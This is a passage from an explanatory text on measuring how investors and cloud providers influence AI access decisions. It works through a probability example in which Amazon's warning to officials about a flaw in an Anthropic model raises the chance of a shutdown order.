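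The third row is especially risky for studies that infer owners' wishes from their shareholdings. The fourth can also mislead, because Amazon could warn about a flaw without asking for a ban. It may have wanted Anthropic to repair the safeguards while the model stayed on sale. The safest entry would record the warning as an action and leave Amazon's preference about the shutdown blank.

Influence through a government has two steps, and a researcher can estimate each separately. Suppose that Amazon's warning raised the chance of an order that week from 20% to 70%. Suppose also that an order made a shutdown certain, while without one there was a 5% chance that Anthropic would withdraw the models anyway. The chance of a shutdown is then:

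With the warning: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 71.5%

Without the warning: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%

Amazon's influence on the shutdown in this example is the difference, 47.5 percentage points, even though Amazon never asked Anthropic for anything. A study limited to contacts between owners and developers would miss this influence, and so would a regression that controlled for government orders. Similarly, comparing only platform operators could hide the investors' influence in the example of the 30 applicants.

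A register of access decisions would therefore also need to record when companies contacted officials who could compel the developer, and what those officials were already planning.

Ownership may have had little to do with Amazon's success. Officials would have had reason to listen to a large cloud provider with its own security researchers even if it had never bought a share in Anthropic. But a warning from an investor is more believable than one from a competitor, because the investor stands to lose money if officials act on it. Comparing how officials responded to Amazon and to the other five companies would help to separate these possibilities, if those companies' names and messages became public. The most valuable missing evidence is a record of what officials intended to do about Fable 5 on 10 June, the day before Jassy called.
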